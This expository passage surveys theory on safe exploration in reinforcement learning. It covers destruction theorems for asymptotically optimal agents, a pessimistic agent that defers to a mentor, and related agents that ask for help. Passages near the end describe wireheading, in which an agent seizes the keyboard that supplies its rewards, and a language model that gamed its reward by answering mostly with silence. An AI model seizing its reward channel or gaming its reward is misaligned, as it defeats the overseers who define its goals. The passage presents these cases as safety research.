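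The proof of the impossibility theorem shows how an agent can fail by exploring too little. In a simple environment, going up pays 0.5 and going down pays 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of down moves, because each run would pull its value well below 0.5. Let $T$ be a step after which it makes no more such runs. Lattimore and Hutter then define a second environment, identical to the first except that a long enough run of down moves after step $T$ unlocks a reward of 1 for every further down move. The agent never discovers this, so its value stays at or below 0.5, although a policy that always goes down would have a value of at least 0.75.

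A deterministic agent always stops at the same $T$, so one can build that number into the second environment. A randomising agent can keep exploring forever while its probability of exploring at each step shrinks to zero. Its value averages over coin tosses it hasn't made yet, so a small chance of exploring lowers that value only slightly. When a deterministic agent is about to explore, its value drops by the full loss from exploring.

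At each step, Inq considers "expeditions" of every length $m$, which are the plans expected to yield the most information over $m$ steps. It takes the next action of an expedition with a probability proportional to the expected information, up to a limit of $1/\big(m^2(m+1)\big)$, which is 1/12 for a two-step expedition. Inq decides at every step whether to continue, because committing to long expeditions would repeatedly make its value drop sharply. Thompson sampling does commit for a whole horizon, and Leike gives an example in which it fails the strong condition for this reason.

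The prior contains only a finite amount of uncertainty, so Inq's probability of exploring goes to zero, and its predictions about every course of action become accurate over any fixed number of steps. The proof requires a bounded horizon, as with geometric discounting, so that the agent doesn't become more far-sighted over time. Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent can be strongly optimal without this condition. They tested a simplified Inq on grids with one source of reward and no traps. On a 20-by-20 grid, it did about as well as BayesExp and better than Thompson sampling.

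### The "Try Everything" lemma

Leike had already summed up the dilemma, crediting the wording to Toby Ord: an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues prove a precise version of this in their 2020 paper, starting with a lemma they call "Try Everything".

Suppose an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments keeps coming across a lever, which it has pulled 40 times without benefit. To see whether it could now leave the lever alone forever, imagine an environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the 41st pull and then gives a reward of 1 at every step.

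If the agent never makes the 41st pull, it has the same experiences in both environments. But in the imagined one, the best attainable value is 1 whenever the lever is within reach, because one pull would bring the maximum reward from then on. The agent's value stays below 1 by some margin, as it does in the true environment, so the gap never closes. The imagined environment is also computable, so this contradicts the assumption that the agent is strongly optimal in every computable environment. The agent must therefore pull a 41st time, and the same reasoning applies to the 42nd.

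The lemma shows that if a program can recognise a kind of situation, and that kind of situation recurs infinitely often, then with probability 1 the agent carries out any given finite computable plan from it infinitely often. For a weakly optimal agent, the share of steps at which the situation occurs must also not shrink to zero, because weak optimality allows the agent to fall short of optimal value as long as the shortfalls become rare enough.

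The argument relies on Cohen and colleagues' No Heaven assumption, that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching 1. If the agent were already receiving nearly the maximum reward forever, the imagined heaven would offer nothing better and the agent could stop exploring. The assumption allows a reward of 1 infinitely often, as long as lower rewards keep the value from approaching 1. BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq try everything even when the assumption fails.

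### Destroyed or incapacitated

If each pull of the lever has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving 500 pulls is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 per cent, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. This reasoning leads from the lemma to the two main theorems.

Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible infinitely often if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. They prove in Theorem 1 that, for a strongly optimal agent in an environment that satisfies the No Heaven assumption, each event has probability 1 of either happening or ceasing to be accessible in this sense. Theorem 2 extends this result to weakly optimal agents, but only for opportunities that recur at a positive share of steps. If the agent could reach the lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, only Theorem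 1 would apply.

Destruction is one such event. The theorems don't depend on how one defines it, so it could mean that all later rewards are 0 or that the agent's actions no longer affect anything. If destruction becomes inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues call the agent "incapacitated". They reason that an advanced agent in the real world could lose every means of destroying itself only by losing much of its power to act, though they grant that the term doesn't suit a chess program. The term is an interpretation, since the theorem would also hold for an agent that had moved somewhere without hazards and lost little by moving.

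The theorems also don't establish when the event will happen. An agent that pulled the lever with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ would pull it about 14 times in its first million steps, at a total risk of about 13 per cent. It would need around $10^{217}$ steps to reach an average of 500 pulls. Whether an asymptotically optimal agent would come to harm within any realistic period therefore depends on how fast it explores, which the definition of optimality does not specify.

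Researchers already knew that agents with low regret in ergodic environments fall into traps when placed in environments that have them. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than low regret, and Cohen and colleagues consider their result more substantial because even this weaker requirement is enough to doom the agent.

### A Bayesian agent that sensibly stops

These theorems don't apply to a Bayesian agent, because it isn't asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau had proved that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. According to Leike, Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", because the agent decides its current strategy is good enough. Cohen and colleagues defend this behaviour with an example.

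One action always pays 0.5. A second action pays 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on, or it pays 0 forever. The agent gives "forever" a weight of 1/2 and each starting step $i=0,1,2,\ldots$ a weight of $1/\big(2(i+1)(i+2)\big)$, so the possibility that the second action pays from the outset has a weight of 1/4. The discount is 0.9. If the agent tries the second action once at the start and goes back to the first if it fails, the expected value is

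$$0.25\times 1 + 0.75\times 0.9\times 0.5 = 0.5875 .$$

Never trying it is worth 0.5, so the agent should explore. Suppose it tries the second action at step 100 and receives 0. That rules out every starting step up to 100 and raises the weight of "forever" to 102/103. Another try is now worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\times 1\approx 0.455 ,$$

which is less than 0.5. The agent stops for good. If the second action starts paying at step 200, the agent will miss it and receive half of what it could have had, forever. It accepts a risk of about 1 per cent of being in a world like that.

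Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk is no longer worthwhile. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, though it bothered him that he could never find out. But whether stopping is wise depends on whether the prior is good. The agent with the dogmatic prior also refuses to explore because it calculates that the risk isn't worthwhile, and an outsider who saw only its refusal couldn't tell it from the sensible agent.

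### What the theorems mean for the optimistic agent

The destruction theorems don't apply directly to Sunehag and Hutter's agent. They concern agents that are asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance. Sunehag and Hutter proved their guarantees for narrower classes, and Cohen and colleagues say that optimism yields weak asymptotic optimality only "in a restricted set of environments".

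The example with two actions shows the difference this makes. Suppose an optimistic agent considers only 101 environments. In 100 of them, the second action starts giving a reward of 1 at a different step from 0 to 99, and in the last it never does. If the last environment is the true one, the agent tries the second action 100 times in a row, because at every step the action would immediately give a reward of 1 in some remaining environment. After the hundredth failure, only the true environment remains, and the agent takes the first action from then on. The lemma doesn't imply another try, because the class contains no environment in which the 101st try leads to heaven.

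The proof depends on whether the class contains these imagined heavens. A finite class can't contain all of them, but a list of all computable deterministic environments would. If the optimistic agent is weakly optimal over such a list, and the true environment is on it and satisfies the No Heaven assumption, the reasoning behind Theorem 2 also applies to that agent.

However, a restricted class doesn't make the optimistic agent safe. Even when its class contains only A and B, the agent presses the button on the first step. BayesExp waits for its threshold to fall first, and a Thompson sampler that gives A a weight of 0.001 would probably choose the safe action for hundreds of draws before pressing the button.

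## Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020) write in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent "directly inspired this work". The pessimistic agent acts as if it were in the least favourable of a set of environments, whereas the optimistic agent assumes the most favourable. This pessimism discourages the agent from doing anything new, while optimism makes an agent explore.

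### Reversing the optimistic rule

The pessimistic agent weighs a countable class of environments as the Bayesian agent does. At each step it ranks the environments by their current weight and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. Write $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$ for this set. The agent then follows

$$\pi^\beta \in \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) .$$

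The agent evaluates each policy in the environment from the set where that policy does worst, then picks the policy whose worst value is highest. If $\beta$ is 0.95, Cohen and Hutter call the agent 95 per cent pessimistic. If $\beta$ is close to 0, the set contains only the most probable environment, so the agent plans for that one.

Unlike the optimistic rule, the pessimistic rule uses weights, which are needed to determine which environments are too improbable to consider. For every policy, the class of all computable environments includes one that gives a reward of 0 forever. Without a cut-off, every policy would have a worst-case value of 0, and the agent would have no basis for choosing between them.

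In the button case, suppose environment A has a weight of 0.9 and environment B, where the button is a trap, has a weight of 0.1. At $\beta=0.95$, A's weight is below the threshold, so the set contains both environments. Pressing then has a worst-case value of 0, compared with 0.5 for playing safe, so the agent does not press. At $\beta=0.8$, the set contains only A and the agent presses. The Bayesian agent presses once A's weight exceeds 0.5, whereas the pessimistic agent with $\beta=0.95$ requires a weight above 0.95.

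### Why the agent needs a mentor

A pessimistic agent may never learn on its own. If the agent on the six-state line gives the good line and the bad line equal weight, and $\beta$ is 0.95, it stays at home forever because walking means a loss on the bad line whatever the discount, whereas a Bayesian agent that was patient enough would walk.

Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor, a person or trusted policy that can choose an action in the agent's place. The agent assigns weights to possible mentor policies as well as to possible environments, and updates them when it sees the mentor act. At each step it draws one environment and one mentor policy at random according to their weights, and calculates the value of that policy in that environment. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case value is 0.

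Suppose the 95 per cent pessimist in the button case thinks it equally likely that the mentor always presses and that the mentor always plays safe. The agent's own worst-case value is 0.5. It draws A and the pressing mentor with probability $0.9\times 0.5=0.45$, and the mentor's policy is then worth 1. With a margin drawn evenly between 0 and 2, the agent defers in a quarter of those cases, or about 11 per cent of the time overall. If the mentor presses and A is true, the agent receives 1 from then on. If the mentor plays safe, the agent rules out the pressing mentor, stops deferring and collects 0.5 forever.

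In the heaven and hell example, a pessimistic agent whose set of possible environments includes both versions finds that either first action might lead to hell. Every policy therefore has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent asks its mentor. This helps only if the mentor knows more than the agent does.

Cohen and colleagues had already used a mentor for their agent Mentee, which they present alongside their destruction theorems. Mentee maximises expected reward like a Bayesian agent, but it lets the mentor do its exploring and defers more often when it expects to learn more. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a one-in-five chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The test favoured Mentee because the mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, though it otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward than BayesExp, Inq,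 Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, while deferring on about 7 per cent of steps. Cohen and colleagues caution that only Mentee's exploration is safe. It could still walk into a trap while exploiting if its model of the world generalised badly.

In the forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a co-author of the paper sums up the lesson as "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." When a reader suggested using a Bayesian agent, the co-author replied that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its prior.

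### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the pessimistic policy eventually at least matches that of the mentor's policy, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. Both results hold for every $\beta$, provided that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are in the classes the agent considers. The results also require actual rewards to stay above some small positive number, so that the agent's worst-case value is 0 only finitely often.

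The proof is roughly by contradiction. Suppose the mentor's policy were clearly better than the agent's at infinitely many steps. The agent would keep deferring to the mentor with at least some fixed probability at those steps, so it would keep seeing where the mentor's policy leads. All the environments in its set would come to predict those results correctly, and the worst-case value of the mentor's policy would approach its true value. But the agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case value, so its own policy would have to be at least as good.

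The comparison starts from the agent's present history, as it does in asymptotic optimality. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, therefore group this guarantee with others that do not count earlier errors. Protection against traps has to come from a separate theorem.

### Events without precedent

Theorem 11 in Cohen and Hutter's paper states that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take the action that makes a given event happen for the first time, so either the mentor takes that action or the event never happens. An event here is a set of histories that each end with an action, such as all histories in which the agent has just pressed a particular button.

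Let $\mu$ be the true environment, $E$ an event that has not yet happened, and $\mu_E$ an environment that behaves exactly like $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. If a program can check for $E$ within the time and memory limits that define the agent's class of environments, $\mu_E$ is also in the class and has a positive weight. Until $E$ happens, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ assign the same probability to everything the agent sees, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.

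The agent's set leaves out environments with a combined weight of less than $1-\beta$. If $\mu_E$ has more weight than that, it must be in the set, so any policy that causes $E$ at the next step has a worst-case value of 0. The agent takes another action if some other policy has a positive worst-case value and asks the mentor if none does, so in both cases it does not cause $E$ itself.

This could fail only if a run of misleading observations made the weight of $\mu$, and with it the weight of $\mu_E$, fall too far. The probability that the weight of the true environment ever falls to $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$. This gives the bound

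$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \;\ge\; 1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)} .$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment, and $c_E$ is the prior weight of $\mu_E$ divided by that of $\mu$. The more complicated $E$ is, the smaller $c_E$ tends to be.

Suppose $w(\mu)$ is 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.1. For 95 per cent assurance, $(1-\beta)/0.001$ must be at most 0.05, so $\beta$ must be at least 0.99995. At that level, $\mu_E$ stays in the set unless the weight of $\mu$ falls from 0.01 to 0.0005. The probability of this twentyfold drop is at most one in twenty. At $\beta=0.99$, the formula gives a negative number, so it provides no guarantee.

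The designers don't have to define the event, as long as they can choose a class and a $\beta$ that cover events of its complexity. Cohen's AI Alignment Forum post about the agent, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead", which nobody could write down as a formal condition.

The imagined environment is much like the one behind Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, but Cohen and Hutter use the threat to keep an agent away from disasters. In the earlier example, such a threat needed a weight of about 0.91 to hold back the Bayesian agent, whereas a pessimist with $\beta=0.99995$ takes seriously any threat with a weight above 0.00005. The mentor can also show the pessimist that the threat is false, since a positive reward after the mentor causes $E$ would rule out $\mu_E$.

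### The price of pessimism

The theorem assumes that the true environment is in the agent's class. If B is true but the class contains only A, the agent presses the button at any $\beta$. Cohen and Hutter argue that the assumption is harmless if the class is as large as the set of all computable environments. But in a class that large, the true environment's weight $w(\mu)$ may be extremely small. If the environment's shortest program has 100 bits, $w(\mu)$ is about $10^{-30}$. With $c_E=0.1$, the designers would then have to set $\beta$ within about $4\times 10^{-33}$ of 1.

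Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could take all the actions at the beginning. The agent would learn from them, and its weights at the end of that period would become its new prior. If the true environment then had a weight of 0.5, a $\beta$ of 0.9975 would be enough. This does not help with $c_E$, which stays the same however much the agent observes, as long as $E$ has not happened. If checking for $E$ adds 10 bits to the program, $c_E$ is about 0.001 and $\beta$ must be about 0.999975, even after this initial period.

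A high $\beta$ makes the agent ask for a lot of help. Suppose the true environment has a weight of 1/2, and the rest of the weight belongs to environments that are identical except that each gives a reward of 0 from some step on, whatever the agent does. The one whose rewards stop at step $n$ has a weight of $1/\big(2n(n+1)\big)$. By step $n$, the agent has ruled out all the earlier stopping points, so the true environment has a weight of $n/(n+1)$. As long as this is no more than $\beta$, the agent's set also contains the environment whose rewards stop at step $n$, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0 and the agent asks the mentor. With $\beta=0.95$, it asks at each of the first 19 steps, and with $\beta=0.99995$, at each of the first 19,999.

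michaelcohen admits that it isn't clear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that one could confidently call safe. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, doubts that any such method can both rule out every catastrophe and be useful enough to replace other AI techniques, since the agent might end up always deferring. The theorem on deferring rules this out in the limit, but it doesn't limit how long the agent takes to become independent.

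There is also some experimental evidence against extreme caution. Cohen and Hutter cite Chris Gaskett's 2003 finding that always maximising an agent's worst-case return does more harm than good. Cohen and Hutter's agent differs because it ignores improbable environments, and those it keeps come to match the true environment under the agent's own policy. But the safety theorem requires $\beta$ to be close to 1, and the agent ignores fewer improbable environments as $\beta$ approaches 1.

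A pessimistic agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones. If A is the true environment, pressing the button for the first time is an unprecedented event, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent gives up half its possible reward forever unless the mentor presses it. The theorem also stops covering an event once it has happened. If a mentor driving a car has one minor collision, the theorem no longer covers "the car hits something". "The car hits a pedestrian" is still unprecedented, but it is a more complicated event, so protection against it requires a higher $\beta$.

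The theorem also covers only the action that completes an event. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which a mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, where heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5. At every $\beta$, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, because it must match the mentor's average reward of 0.75 at every late step and a run that begins with tails has to make up the loss. So even a very pessimistic agent does not become indistinguishable from its mentor, which Cohen and Hutter had wondered about.

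An outside observer would eventually become 99 per cent certain that the choices don't come from a fair coin, an event that would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. This does not contradict the safety theorem. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent probably avoids the last choice of heads that would convince the observer, but the mentor makes it sooner or later. The agent may therefore create a situation in which an ordinary action by the mentor causes something new. One could instead define the event as an action that will probably lead to $E$ later, but michaelcohen notes that this event may be too complex for the agent's class.

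In this example, the agent does better by diverging from the mentor, because heads yields more reward. Cohen and Hutter expect pessimistic agents to outperform human mentors on complex tasks too, arguing informally that people often overlook patterns that their own observations make 99 per cent certain. If the guarantee requires $\beta=0.99995$, the agent can rely only on patterns that are more than 99 per cent certain.

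They also argue informally that pessimism could prevent wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of whatever delivers its reward. Suppose an operator types in the rewards on a keyboard. The agent might hypothesise that reward depends on how satisfied the operator is, or that it depends on which keys someone presses. A Bayesian agent could benefit from taking over the keyboard to find out which is true. A pessimist considering both hypotheses would expect little reward from doing so, because the operator would be dissatisfied. Cohen and Hutter say that this argument for safety needs more rigour than the argument that wireheading is a danger. michaelcohen suspects that a much lower $\beta$ than the safety theorem requires would be enough to prevent wireheading, which would make this benefit easier to obtain.

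Nobody can run the agent with a large class of environments, because it would have to weigh and plan for too many of them. Cohen and Hutter hope that approximations will preserve its caution, but they have no proof of this. One idea in the forum post is to train an adversary to look for a simple environment that fits the past but in which the agent's plan turns out badly.

### Other agents that ask for help

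*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) had already combined exploration with a safety check. Kosoy's agent samples a hypothesis and finds the best action under it, much like Thompson sampling. It takes that action only if, under every hypothesis it has not yet discarded, the advisor might take it too. Otherwise it lets the advisor choose. This resembles the cautious agent that Sunehag and Hutter had sketched, which first removes dangerous actions and then pursues the best remaining one.

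The advisor must never enter a trap and must choose the best long-term action with at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 0.1 in the button case, the advisor presses about one time in ten in A and never in B. Whenever the agent would otherwise press, it delegates to the advisor, which avoids the trap because the advisor would never press in B. If the advisor presses, the environment must be A. If the advisor plays safe 50 times in a row, the agent can discard A, because the probability of such a run in A is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5 per cent.

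Kosoy proves that as the agent becomes more far-sighted, its regret relative to following the best policy from the start goes to zero as a share of the total reward. This is a stronger result than matching a mentor from the present history, but Kosoy assumes finitely many hypotheses, each a Markov decision process with finitely many states. Cohen and Hutter assume much less about the environment and don't require the mentor to perform well.

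Plaut and colleagues remove the limit on the number of states. Their agent asks for help when its present state is unlike any it has seen. They assume local generalisation, which means that the mentor's action in a similar situation is almost as good as the mentor's action in the present one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) uses the same assumption. Regret per step and the rate of asking both go to zero. Regret is measured against a mentor who starts from the same state as the agent, so falling into a trap counts against the agent. The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If it takes ten numbers to describe a state, the bound on regret per step falls only by about half over the first million steps.

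In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) apply pessimism to imitation. Developers often train a language model to earn reward while penalising it for straying from a model that imitates people. In a new situation, a Bayesian imitator can't rule out actions that people would never take, so it must give them some probability. The trained agent can exploit this. In one experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a student's replies sounded positive. Despite the penalty, it learned to answer mostly with silence.

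Their alternative gives each action the lowest probability any likely model of the person assigns to it. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the pessimistic imitator uses 0.7 and 0.1 and asks for help with the remaining probability, 0.2. As long as the true model stays among the likely models, the imitator never makes an action more probable than the person would. An action the person would never take therefore has zero probability, and a limited penalty keeps the trained agent from taking it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested only the failure of ordinary imitation, because they know of no practical way to compute the pessimistic version.
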